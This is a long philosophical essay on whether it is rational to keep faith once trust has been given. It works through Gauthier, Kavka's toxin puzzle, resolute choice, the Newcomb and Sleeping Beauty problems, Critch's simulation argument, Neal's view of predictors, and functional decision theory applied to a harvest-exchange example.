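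So Gauthier proposes a different test. You should honour an assurance unless doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never given it. The promise to meet fails because of the interview, and the offer of $100 passes because paying too much still leaves you no worse off than having no deal. In the harvest case, you will end up with 90 if you clear the field and would have had 0 without the assurance, so you should clear it. If rain makes the work so hard that it will leave you 150 worse off, you would end up at −50 and may leave. Gauthier reaches the same answer as Shemmer's account of what trustworthy people do, but without assuming that you care about being trustworthy.

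### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case with the same structure but no neighbour to let down. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which you trust completely, will check for the intention at midnight. If it finds the intention, the money will be in your account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you keep it even if you decide not to drink.

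The money is harder to earn than it looks. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, you don't intend to drink the toxin. The contract forbids giving yourself a reason to drink it, such as by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, and it also forbids hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. By midnight you are left telling yourself that you will drink it.

Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, any more than we can believe whatever we like. Intentions depend on reasons for the act, and the million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about exactly what prevents you from forming the intention.

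Gauthier says you should drink. Suppose the billionaire let you spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. You would surely accept a horrible night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same million without the horrible night. Gauthier answers people who think it crazy to swallow poison for nothing by saying that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

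Kavka could agree that it would be rational to make sure you will drink. But the puzzle is about someone who has a choice when the time comes, and someone on the couch, like Schwarz's automaton, has none.

Gauthier needs a further principle, which Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, formulates roughly as follows: if it is rational to intend an act, and circumstances turn out as you expected, it is rational to do it. Usually, an intention is rational because the act is. For example, it is rational to intend to go to the dentist because it is rational to go. In the toxin puzzle, however, you are supposed to drink because you earlier formed a profitable intention to drink.

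Levy rejects this. Forming the intention was rational because it would earn you a million dollars, but drinking the toxin will earn you nothing. He also considers whether the intention was a promise to yourself. If so, you made it for money that your past self already has, so breaking it hurts nobody. You formed the intention to serve your overall interests, and pouring the toxin away now serves them better. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and called the resulting advice irrational.

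Your neighbour, unlike the billionaire, will lose something if you don't follow through. This may be why far more people feel that you should clear the field than that you should drink the toxin. If so, the feeling probably has more to do with what you owe your neighbour than with your own aims, and the harvest case gives Gauthier less support than it seems to.

### When to stick to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a general theory of this kind, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person chooses the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if she would rank another option higher when the time comes. Under the alternative, sophisticated choice, a person predicts what she will want to do at each later point and considers only plans that she will actually follow. A sophisticated farmer foresees that she would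 leave for Florida, so she can't plan to return the help and gets 0, while a resolute farmer gets 90.

McClennen thinks of this as cooperation between your earlier and later selves, and argues that your later self has a reason to follow the plan when both selves do better with it than without it. The resolute farmer's later self does have 90 where she might have had 0. But by the time she acts, she has already received the help, so 0 is no longer possible. She can have 90 or 100, and McClennen has to show why the comparison with 0 should still matter to her.

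The philosopher Michael Bratman wanted a theory somewhere between the two. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) describes how we settle on partial plans, fill them in as we go, and use them to organise our lives and coordinate with other people. Plans would be little use for this if we reopened them whenever we felt like doing something else. But Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman finds resolute choice too restrictive, because it leaves people unable to respond when they come to rank their options differently. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare a resolute agent to a machine locked into its plan.

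Bratman's solution is a "no-regret" condition, under which you should stick to a plan if you would be glad at the end that you had and would regret it if you hadn't. Suppose you decide to have one glass of wine because you have an early train. At ten o'clock, you would rather have a second glass than a good night's sleep. In the morning you will be glad if you stopped at one and sorry if you didn't, so you should stop, even though you would prefer not to at ten.

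This is a sensible account of willpower, but it gives you no reason to drink the toxin. You would spend a day in pain for money that was already yours, and you would have nothing to regret if you didn't drink it. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle. The same reasoning applies to the harvest. A trustworthy farmer might regret leaving, but the loss of 10 already takes her regrets into account, so by her own values she will be glad in Florida that she left.

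### Threats and bad luck

If it is rational to keep your word because giving it was a good idea, it might also be rational to carry out a threat because making it was a good idea. Gauthier once accepted this. MacIntosh (2013) describes the nuclear case that made this view notorious in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. You want as little harm as possible, and your best hope of preventing an attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate. If the enemy attacks anyway, Gauthier's 1984 theory implies that you should retaliate, even though this will add to the harm and protect nobody. Some philosophers took this as proof that the whole theory was wrong, including the part about keeping agreements.

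The 1994 test seems to separate the two. Gauthier illustrates it with another pair of farmers, who share the upkeep of a lane. Your neighbour, whose farm lies beyond yours, decides to stop contributing, knowing that you need your stretch of the lane and will maintain it anyway. You threaten to let the lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and you carry it out, you will have no usable lane, which is worse for you than doing all the work yourself, as you would have done without the threat. You would have been better off never making the threat, so by the test you shouldn't carry it out.

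An assurance normally comes due after it has worked, when your neighbour has already helped you, whereas a threat comes due after it has failed. This difference seems at first to let Gauthier say that it is rational to keep promises but not to carry out failed threats.

Luck undermines the argument that if it pays to be trustworthy, it is rational to act that way. In one of Gauthier's own examples, your neighbour gets 9 if neither of you helps, 10 if you exchange help, and 0 if they help and you don't. You get 5 if neither helps and 10 if you take the help and leave. An exchange gives you an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0, and you will know which before you have to return the help.

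An assurance to return the help whatever happens looks worth giving, because you can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 from it, which is better than 5. But if you are unlucky, honouring it will leave you with 0, when you would have had 5 if you had never given it. By the test, you should then break it. You know this in advance, so you can't sincerely give it. You could promise to help only if you are lucky, but your neighbour would then expect 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than the 9 they can get by staying at home. So they don't help, and you end up with 5.

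The unlucky farmer is in the same position as someone whose threat has failed, because each took a reasonable gamble and lost. Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that assurances involving risk therefore face the same difficulty that Gauthier saw in threats. In MacIntosh's example, the other person will make his cooperation 80% likely, provided you make yours certain. Your assurance looks like a promise but has the structure of a threat, because if he turns out not to have cooperated, you have to cooperate knowing that you got nothing for it.

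It matters how often such cases arise, and they are surely very common. A builder who quotes a fixed price may hit rock while digging. People often rely on someone's word precisely because it is supposed to hold when things turn out badly for the person who gave it.

Finkelstein considers whether Gauthier could say that a chance of benefit is a benefit. Then even the unlucky farmer would have received something for her assurance, an 80% chance of a good exchange, and might have reason to honour it. But someone whose threat has failed also had a chance that it would work, and it is hard to see why the chance would count as a benefit for the farmer but not for the person who made the threat.

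Gauthier's own remedy is to assess policies as well as single assurances. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating once may lose it money, but it can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Gauthier thinks this makes retaliation rational. The builder could rationally honour his unlucky quote for the same reason, since fixed prices have won him plenty of other jobs. Gauthier would still forbid apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on you if you had to carry them out, because no earlier gains could make up for it.

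This lets some threats back in, and it also seems to bring back the coconut case. The man would have died years ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats, so he is better off for having adopted the policy even if he dies today. He should therefore apparently ignore this threat too, although the rescue party is watching from the beach.

### Joe's proposal

MacIntosh argues that both of Gauthier's theories reduce to the standard one. He suggests that if you would gain by intending to keep a promise, you should first change what you want. A farmer, for example, should come to care more about keeping promises than about the 10, so that clearing the field will be what she most wants to do. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, but MacIntosh thinks the alternatives involve contradictions.

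*Newcomb's problem happened to me*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong user Academian, describes someone who claims to have done something like this. Joe wanted to marry Kate. She wouldn't accept him unless he was certain that he would never try to leave her. He thought there was a 90% chance that they would be happy together, which he valued at 125, and a 10% chance that they would be unhappy, which he valued at −125. Kate was sure to believe a sincere proposal and had a 50% chance of believing an insincere one. If she believed him, there was an 80% chance that she would say yes. Joe's sums were:

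- Marriage: 0.9 × 125 − 0.1 × 125 = 100
- Sincere proposal: 0.8 × 100 = 80
- Insincere proposal: 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40

The last figure slightly understates the value of an insincere proposal, because an insincere Joe would leave if he were unhappy. If leaving returned him to 0, marriage would be worth 112.5 to him and an insincere proposal 45, which is still much less than 80. But Joe believed that he would leave if the marriage went badly, so he couldn't make the proposal worth 80.

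By his own account, he solved the problem by making a moral commitment never to leave, and then proposed sincerely. Some commenters doubted that anyone can make such a commitment. One put the chance of divorce at about 95% if Joe became unhappy. Another saw no reason to think people can bind themselves for decades without outside help, such as a contract that would make divorce expensive.

Another reply is that Joe had only changed his own payoffs. If breaking his promise would now hurt him enough to outweigh the misery of staying, he no longer gains by leaving, and a causal decision theorist would stay too. If it wouldn't, he was still going to leave and his proposal was insincere. On Joe's figures, his conscience would have to make leaving more than 125 worse for him before staying became the better choice.

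That may be a good description of how people become trustworthy, and Parfit would not object to it. But it makes keeping a promise rational only by making it better for the person who keeps it. Suppose that Joe's conscience has grown, but only enough to make leaving 100 worse. Kate misjudged him, they married, and he is miserable. He will be at −125 if he stays and −100 if he leaves. On the standard theory, he should leave. He should also leave by Gauthier's test, since he would have been at 0 if he had never proposed. Only a resolute chooser would stay, because sincerely promising to stay was worth 80 at the time.

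## Can a decision be taking place in someone else's head?

Kate has already accepted Joe by the time he is miserable, and your own corn is in the barn by the time you look at your neighbour's uncut field. Gauthier and Parfit disagree about what follows from this, but both assume you know the trustor has already decided. Critch, the Academian who told Joe's story, thinks you can't be sure of that. He returned to the subject six years later in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb’s Problem*.

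He begins with the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of making the present worse in order to repair a past you can't change. Clearing a field for someone whose help you already have looks like an example. Critch thinks the instinct against doing this is usually sound but goes wrong when someone has reasoned about you before trusting you, because your way of deciding then operates in their head as well as in yours. In the harvest case, his argument goes like this:

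1. Before helping, your neighbour worked out what you would do once your corn was in. They imagined you standing where you are now and ran through your way of deciding.
2. Any test you use to check that you are the real farmer comes out the same way in your neighbour's imagination. If your rule is "leave if I am conscious, otherwise clear the field", a neighbour who predicts you correctly must be following the instruction to leave.
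3. So your way of deciding can't establish whether it is operating in your head after the harvest or in your neighbour's head before it.
4. If it is operating in your neighbour's head, clearing the field is what gets the real you helped.

You can't tell from your full barn whether your decision is taking place in your neighbour's head, because your neighbour had to imagine the barn full too. The same is true in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Followers of both causal and evidential decision theory took the extra thousand there because they could see the million. But the predictor has to imagine you seeing the million to forecast what you would do. If you might be the imagined person, you can follow either theory and still leave the thousand.

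Critch would leave the thousand even if the big box looked empty, so that a predictor who never errs could not leave it empty without contradiction. This reasoning doesn't apply to the harvest. Your neighbour only wants to know what you would do if they helped you, so harvesting their field after they had stayed at home would lose you 10 and gain you nothing.

### How likely is it that you are the imagined one?

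A self-locating belief is a belief about where or when you are, or which of several copies you are. Cooper and colleagues examine what a causal decision theorist should do with such beliefs. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs one exact simulation of you, and you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you are real, it loses you the thousand. The advantage of one-boxing is:

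- 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

So a causal decision theorist should take one box, without any change to the theory. A credence (degree of belief) of one in a thousand that you are the simulation would be just about enough.

The harvest case leaves less room for error. Suppose your policy is to keep faith, and your credence that you are the imagined farmer is *q*. If you are imagined, clearing the field gets the real you helped, and the real you, after returning the help, ends up with 90 instead of 0. If you are real, clearing the field loses you 10. You should therefore clear it if 90*q* > 10(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* is above one tenth. At a credence of one half, clearing the field is worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 40 more than leaving.

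A policy of leaving undermines itself if your neighbour imagines you once and never gets you wrong. They would foresee that you would leave, so they would never help you, and you would have a full barn and a neighbour to repay only in their imagination. If you found yourself in that position, you should conclude that you are imagined, and clear the field.

With a less reliable predictor, it is harder to say how confident you should be, as you look at the boxes, that you are in the simulation. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as someone who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. One-boxers therefore find the million three times in four, and two-boxers one time in four.

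This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. On heads they wake her once, and on tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because she knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

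In Newcomb's problem with the coin, you decide once on heads and twice on tails, once in the simulation and once for real. A halfer gives tails a probability of one half and divides it between the two, so her credence in being simulated is one quarter. A thirder gives tails two thirds, so hers is one third. The advantage of one-boxing is then:

- Thirder: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ 332,667
- Halfer: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = 249,250

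Halfers and thirders agree here only because a million is so much more than a thousand. Suppose the opaque box could hold at most $2,500. Judged in advance, one-boxing is still the better policy, since it is worth 0.75 × 2,500 = 1,875 dollars, while two-boxing is worth 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = 1,625. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is about $167 better and takes one box. A halfer takes both, because the same comparison gives 625 − 750 = −125. So a causal decision theorist who is a halfer can fail to follow the best policy.

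### What has been proved

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this in 1997. They studied people who can't tell apart two occasions when they must choose, such as a driver who doesn't know whether he has already passed the first of two exits. Suppose other things depend on your policy only through exact copies of you. Then a causal decision theorist who is a thirder, and who expects to follow a policy that is best ex ante, has no reason to depart from it. In general, thirding means giving each position a credence in proportion to how often you expect to be in it.

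The theorem holds because a causal decision theorist counts only the effects of this one act. If she weights each position by how often it occurs, the effects she counts across all positions add up to the effect of changing her policy everywhere. With a perfect predictor, the real you and the simulated you each expect to gain 499,500 from one-boxing. The two gains total 999,000, the difference between leaving with a million and leaving with a thousand.

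In 2016, the researcher Jessica Taylor proved a similar theorem for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, as long as the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. Critch says you should be 50% confident that you are real, and takes the figure from a post by Taylor and Ryan Carey.

Evidential decision theorists need a different rule for self-locating belief. They already treat their own choice as evidence of what their copies choose, so thirding would make them count the copies twice. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) therefore pair evidential decision theory with a form of halfing, and causal decision theory with thirding, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

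By Taylor's theorem, the best policy is always one that a causal decision theorist can stick to. The converse is false, because she may also be able to stick to a bad one. Suppose your neighbour imagines the end of the harvest twice, and helps only if you clear the field both times. If you expect to leave, clearing the field on one occasion achieves nothing, because you will leave on the other and your neighbour will stay at home. You therefore have no reason to change, and you get 0 when you could have had 90.

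People who forecast what you will do don't usually run exact copies of you, so Cooper and colleagues tried to extend the result to looser kinds of dependence. In their main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and she tends to choose as Dorothea does. In one version, the dependence is just what it would be if, each time she decided, Theodora imagined Dorothea three times, did what most of the imagined Dorotheas did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six imagined Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is in her sister's head.

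Her best policy is to stay silent about 88% of the time. Given these beliefs, causal decision theory allows that policy, but it also allows her to testify every time, or to follow her worst possible policy, which is to stay silent about 36% of the time.

The figure of 6/7 is also hard to take at face value. Suppose Theodora imagined Dorothea a fourth time on each occasion and ignored the result. Dorothea's credence would rise to 8/9, but causal decision theory would allow the same policies as before. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of beliefs will work. This is no problem if the beliefs are a device for leading a causal decision theorist to the best policy. But if Dorothea is supposed to *believe* that she is probably inside her sister's head, she could reasonably ask for evidence about how many times her sister has imagined her.

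Their method also fails if the slightest change in your policy can change the prediction. Suppose a predictor gives you a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if there was any chance that you would drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to you, no wine is worth 0, and poison is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink. Suppose you expect to follow that policy. If you are in the predictor's head, your choice makes no difference, because the real you won't drink the wine. If you are real, the wine is safe and you would enjoy it. A causal decision theorist will therefore want to drink, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for self-locating belief can prevent this. In the harvest case, the imagined farmer's choice does make a difference, because if she leaves, the real farmer gets no help.

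### Is your neighbour running your mind or reading your record?

These results cover what to do if you might be a copy in someone's head, but not whether a person who decides to trust you has such a copy of you.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that reliably predicting your choice in Newcomb's problem would take a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another you. You could base your choice of boxes on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters, so the predictor would need to know more or less everything about you. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete". If you might be the simulation, your choice can affect the prediction in the ordinary causal way, and he says this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

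Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, had argued along the same lines in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). His answer in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) is more divided. He argues that philosophers have failed to agree for fifty-seven years because they don't ask how the predictor works. He thinks you should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about people like you, and one box if it simulates your thoughts.

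Someone with enough money and few scruples could build a predictor today using statistics. It would sort people into categories by education, blood pressure or taste in sport, and record how often people in each category took one box. It wouldn't have to be very accurate, because evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

Neal defends two-boxing here by starting with a less disputed case. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking is harmless, but that some people have a lesion that causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but quitting would not remove it. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke.

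He then imagines a predictor who makes the same prediction for everyone in Toronto. You learn that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians take one box. If 80% do, the predictor has put $1 million in everyone's opaque box, and if 20% do, it has put nothing in anyone's. If you think of yourself as a typical Torontonian, your own choice is good evidence of what the majority does, so one-boxing would be good news. But one-boxers can't claim to end up richer than two-boxers, because if anyone gets the million, everyone does. Whatever the majority does, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

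Finally, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. It might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. You don't know which, or how any of them is connected to the way you think about boxes. But Neal thinks that if you did know, you would see that you should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. Since this is true of every possible connection, you should also take both when you don't know which one is real.

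The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, rejects this last step. He thinks you face two different problems before and after you learn about the connection, and can rationally choose differently in them, because your choice is evidence of what is in the box before you learn about it but not afterwards. Neal replies with a version of Susan's case in which the lesion affects how people make decisions instead of how much they want to smoke. An evidential decision theorist would apparently pay to find out whether she had the lesion, and then smoke regardless of the answer. Neal finds this clearly irrational.

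According to Neal, a predictor can't reach 99.99% accuracy through statistics, because some people's choices will depend on whether a certain memory happens to come back to them or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To predict these people, the predictor would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in. Neal accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious and you can't tell whether you are in it. You should then take one box, which he calculates has the same advantage of $499,500.

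Even then, he doesn't think you should always take one box. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. If one simulated person takes both boxes, the other two can still secure the million. So you do best to take both boxes at random about once in 6,000 times, which gains you eight cents on average. In the harvest, if your neighbour imagined you three times and went with the majority, you would do best to leave at random just under 2% of the time, which would raise your expected payoff from 90 to about 90.09.

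Real neighbours are much more like the predictor with the bowling scores. Your neighbour may have noticed that you have returned every favour for thirty years, or that your family is known for honesty. Neal quotes the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who thought that if Newcomb's predictor is just an excellent judge of character, you have no reason to take only one box. By the same reasoning, you have no reason to clear the field. Parfit's driver doesn't seem to simulate you either. Your voice gives him evidence of what you intend now, and he doesn't have to imagine you at home tomorrow deciding whether to pay.

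Aaronson's argument doesn't show otherwise. You could decide by counting the letters in a friend's name, but you probably won't, and your neighbour can predict most people well enough without considering that possibility. A steady, honest farmer is especially easy to predict from her record, so she has less reason than a capricious one to think that she might be in her neighbour's head.

Some trustors imagine how you will think. Your neighbour may say to themselves: "She'll have the van packed. She'll be tired. But she'll remember that I gave up a day for her." This goes through some of your considerations in roughly the order you might, so it comes closer to running your way of deciding than looking up your record does. The imagined thinking may still be more your neighbour's than yours. Perhaps they are asking what *they* would do with a packed van and a favour to return, and assuming that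 you are similar, in which case the farmer they imagine is using their way of deciding.

Critch doesn't need the imagined version of you to be perfect. He says that your reason to be loyal depends on how valuable the opportunity was and how well the other person understood you, and he would one-box even if the predictor had only a 10% chance of reading him perfectly. But his calculation is about the chance that someone has run your mind exactly. Your neighbour almost certainly has only a sketch of you, and having a sketch that is 10% right is different from having a 10% chance of an exact run.

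To get round this, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should treat anything that will act exactly as you do as if it were a copy of you, even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate you. They point out that you can miss the best policy if the only beings you count as someone you might be are those who see exactly what you see. A twin whose shoes are a different colour from yours would not count, even though her choice still correlates with yours.

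But their most general rule depends only on how the prediction varies with your policy, not on how the prediction is made. If you accepted it, you would have to give some credence to being a forecast that somebody had worked out from bowling scores. The main argument for believing this is that it leads a causal decision theorist to the best policy. That won't persuade Parfit, who already agrees that the policy is best and wants to know why you should act on it now.

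### Can you tell that you are real?

Hardly anyone thinks your neighbour creates a second conscious being by wondering what you will do. You are conscious, so it seems you can rule out being the farmer they imagine. Neal says much the same about a predictor whose detailed simulation of you is a "zombie", meaning it behaves like you but has no experience. You know you are not a zombie, so you are not the simulation, and he thinks you should treat the predictor's forecast like one based on statistics.

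Critch expects this objection. He is willing to suppose that some part of your mind really does know that it is conscious, but he argues that the part that makes the decision can't use this knowledge. If you resolve to leave whenever you are conscious, your neighbour will imagine a conscious farmer, see her leave, and stay at home. Critch calls basing the decision on your being conscious the "my-decision-algorithm-thinks-it-knows-where-it-is fallacy". As a teenager, he practised imagining that he didn't know where his decision was taking place, until he no longer felt tempted to take both boxes.

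He is right that you can't outwit an accurate predictor with a rule like this, but it doesn't follow that you should be unsure whether you are real. A novelist can write that a character pinched herself and knew that she was awake. Her test has the same result as yours would, but that gives you no reason to wonder whether you are in the novel. Your neighbour's imagined farmer is likewise conscious only in the sense that your neighbour supposes she is, so there is no actual farmer who could be mistaken about being conscious.

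Critch has shown that a farmer who acts on her knowledge that she is real will do badly among neighbours who can foresee it. But this is the ex ante argument again, and Parfit's reply to Gauthier, that whether a belief is useful is separate from whether it is true, applies here too.

The objection is much weaker against a full simulation of your brain. If functionalism is true, the simulated farmer has experiences like yours, remembers the same thirty harvests, and is as sure as you are that she is real, so neither of you can tell which one is simulated.

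### Would the imagined farmer care about the real one?

Suppose you might be a simulation. If you are, the predictor will presumably switch you off when the prediction is finished. Why should you care whether someone else gets a million dollars or gets help with the harvest?

If you might be a simulation but don't care what happens to the real you, that possibility gives you no reason to choose one way or the other, so you can decide as if you were real. Neal accepts that a causal decision theorist would then take both boxes, and in the harvest case she would leave. So Critch's argument works only if the imagined farmer cares what happens to the real one.

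Critch says that she should care because people whose copies care about each other do better than people whose copies don't. This is true, but it shows only that the concern is useful to have, and the question was what you should do given the concerns you have. Gauthier's critics raised the same kind of objection to his argument.

Neal has a better argument. He doubts that a simulated person could coherently have no concern for the real one. To be that selfish, you would have to care about "me" and be indifferent to people almost exactly like you. But the person "me" refers to changes from minute to minute. If you cared only about the person having your present thoughts, you would have no reason to care about yourself tomorrow, and so no selfish reason to plan ahead.

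An egoist could answer that she cares about tomorrow's self because she will become that person, whereas the imagined farmer stops existing and never becomes the real one. Whether this matters depends on what you want. If you want a particular farm to do well, or a particular person with your name and history to retire comfortably, the imagined farmer wants the same thing and has a reason to clear the field. If you want yourself to be comfortable, whoever you turn out to be, she has no such reason. Most people have probably never had to decide which of these they want, because in ordinary life the same actions serve both.

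### A later benefit after all

For the imagined farmer, clearing the field has a later benefit because it causes the neighbour to help. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the argument. She still chooses the act with the best expected effects, and has only changed her mind about what those effects might be.

The harvest case was supposed to exclude every later benefit, but Critch reintroduces one by questioning whether your neighbour has helped you yet. If your credence that he hasn't is one half, working gives you an even chance of securing 90 for the real farmer, which is as ordinary a reason to work as the hope of being helped next year. To that extent, Critch rejects the question of whether it is rational to keep faith when nothing more is to be gained, because he thinks you can never be sure you are in that position.

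So the argument doesn't work for someone who *is* sure they are real. Suppose your neighbour tells you, truthfully, that they never imagined you and went entirely by your record. Or suppose you are right to trust your own sense of being real. Your credence that you are in their head is then 0, below the one tenth you would need. Functional decision theorists would still have you clear the field, because they hold that a single decision settles both what your neighbour predicted and what you do. But on Critch's argument, combined with causal decision theory, you are choosing between 90 and 100, and you should leave.

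## What does functional decision theory tell someone already trusted?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should clear the field even if you are certain that you are the real farmer rather than the one in your neighbour's forecast. You are choosing what your decision procedure outputs when your barn is full and you have a neighbour to repay, and that output settles both your neighbour's forecast and your own act.

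Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed the theory, introduce it with two psychological twins in separate rooms. Each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. They know they reason the same way from the same considerations.

A causal decision theorist observes that her choice can't affect her twin's, and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin thinks the same, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist notices that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so either both will cooperate or both will defect. She therefore cooperates and gets the million. Your neighbour is not your twin, but on this theory, if he can forecast your choices accurately, his mental model of you is something like one.

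### Subjunctive dependence

A decision function is a rule that takes someone's beliefs and aims and yields an act. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour subjunctively depends on it, meaning that both would behave differently if the function's output were different. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, though neither affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because buying a green one in one place would not have changed the colour of the other.

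This distinction lets a functional decision theorist treat predictors and lesions differently. Susan's lesion makes her want to smoke and gives her cancer, but it doesn't respond to how she decides, so she can imagine smoking without imagining any change in her lungs. Because Newcomb's predictor does examine how she decides, under FDT she should smoke and take one box. A causal decision theorist smokes and takes two boxes, while an evidential decision theorist, on the usual reading, doesn't smoke and takes one. Neal thinks FDT should recommend smoking even if the lesion works by changing people's decision rules, because what other people with Susan's rule decide is irrelevant to her.

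The three theories differ in what you suppose when you imagine an act. Let *a* be the act, *x* what you have observed, and E(V) the expected value of the outcome:

- EDT: E(V | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*)
- CDT: E(V | Obs = *x*, do(Act = *a*))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

The vertical bar means "given". P stands for your beliefs, and G is a map of what depends on what, logically as well as causally. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and means setting one variable to a chosen value and recalculating only what depends on it. A causal decision theorist sets her own physical act and works out its effects, while a functional decision theorist sets the output of the function she is running and recalculates everything that depends on it, including forecasts other people have already made.

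The formulas also treat observations differently, which matters to someone already trusted. In EDT and CDT, "Obs = *x*" stays true whatever act you imagine. In FDT, you use the observation only to identify *which* output you are choosing, the one for a person who has seen *x*. You can conclude that if this output had been different, you would probably never have seen *x*.

### At the cash machine

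Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem reads people with 99% accuracy, the fare is $1,000, and you value your life at $1,000,000. If we count dying in the desert as 0, a free ride is worth 1,000,000 and a paid one 999,000. You are now in town, standing at the cash machine. On FDT, you reason like this:

1. The output to settle is what you do on finding yourself in town with a driver to pay.
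2. Two things depend on it: whether you pay, and what the driver predicted.
3. If the output is "pay", the driver takes you with probability 0.99. That is worth 0.99 × 999,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 989,010.
4. If the output is "don't pay", the driver takes you only by mistake. That is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000.
5. So you pay.

Followers of the other two theories treat being in town as settled, and get different sums:

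| Theory | Paying | Not paying | Choice | Expected value at the roadside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Don't pay | 10,000 |
| EDT | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Don't pay | 10,000 |
| FDT | 989,010 | 10,000 | Pay | 989,010 |

Step 4 is strange because you suppose that you are probably dying in the desert even though you can see the shops and the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies instead of single acts, but it gives the same answer here. In the harvest case, with a neighbour who is right 95% of the time, returning the help is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 and leaving is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5.

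Yudkowsky and Soares credit the computer scientist Gary Drescher with the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher argued that you can have reason to act for the sake of something your act doesn't cause, as long as that thing would have been different if you had acted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares also list Gauthier and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn among people with similar ideas.

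Spohn argued in 2012 that even causal decision theorists should take one box, because their model of the situation should include the state of mind that leads to their act. If that state of mind also led to the forecast, being in it causes good results. This argument works for a farmer who had decided to return the help before her neighbour came over. It works less well for one who is still undecided once her corn is in the barn, since nothing she decides now can have caused the forecast. On FDT the timing doesn't matter, because the forecast and her decision come from the same calculation.

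### Does this mean controlling the past?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory and understands physics knows that no signal passes from her act at the cash machine to the earlier forecast at the roadside, though it may sound as if she is trying to change the past. She just thinks it foolish to imagine her act changing while the function that produces it, and everything else that depends on that function, stays the same.

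When functional decision theorists say that you control the driver's forecast, they mean only that it depends on how you decide. Nobody can change the forecast from what it was. But if physical laws fix everything in advance, nobody can change the future in that sense either, and people still say that you control whether you have lunch, because that depends on how you decide.

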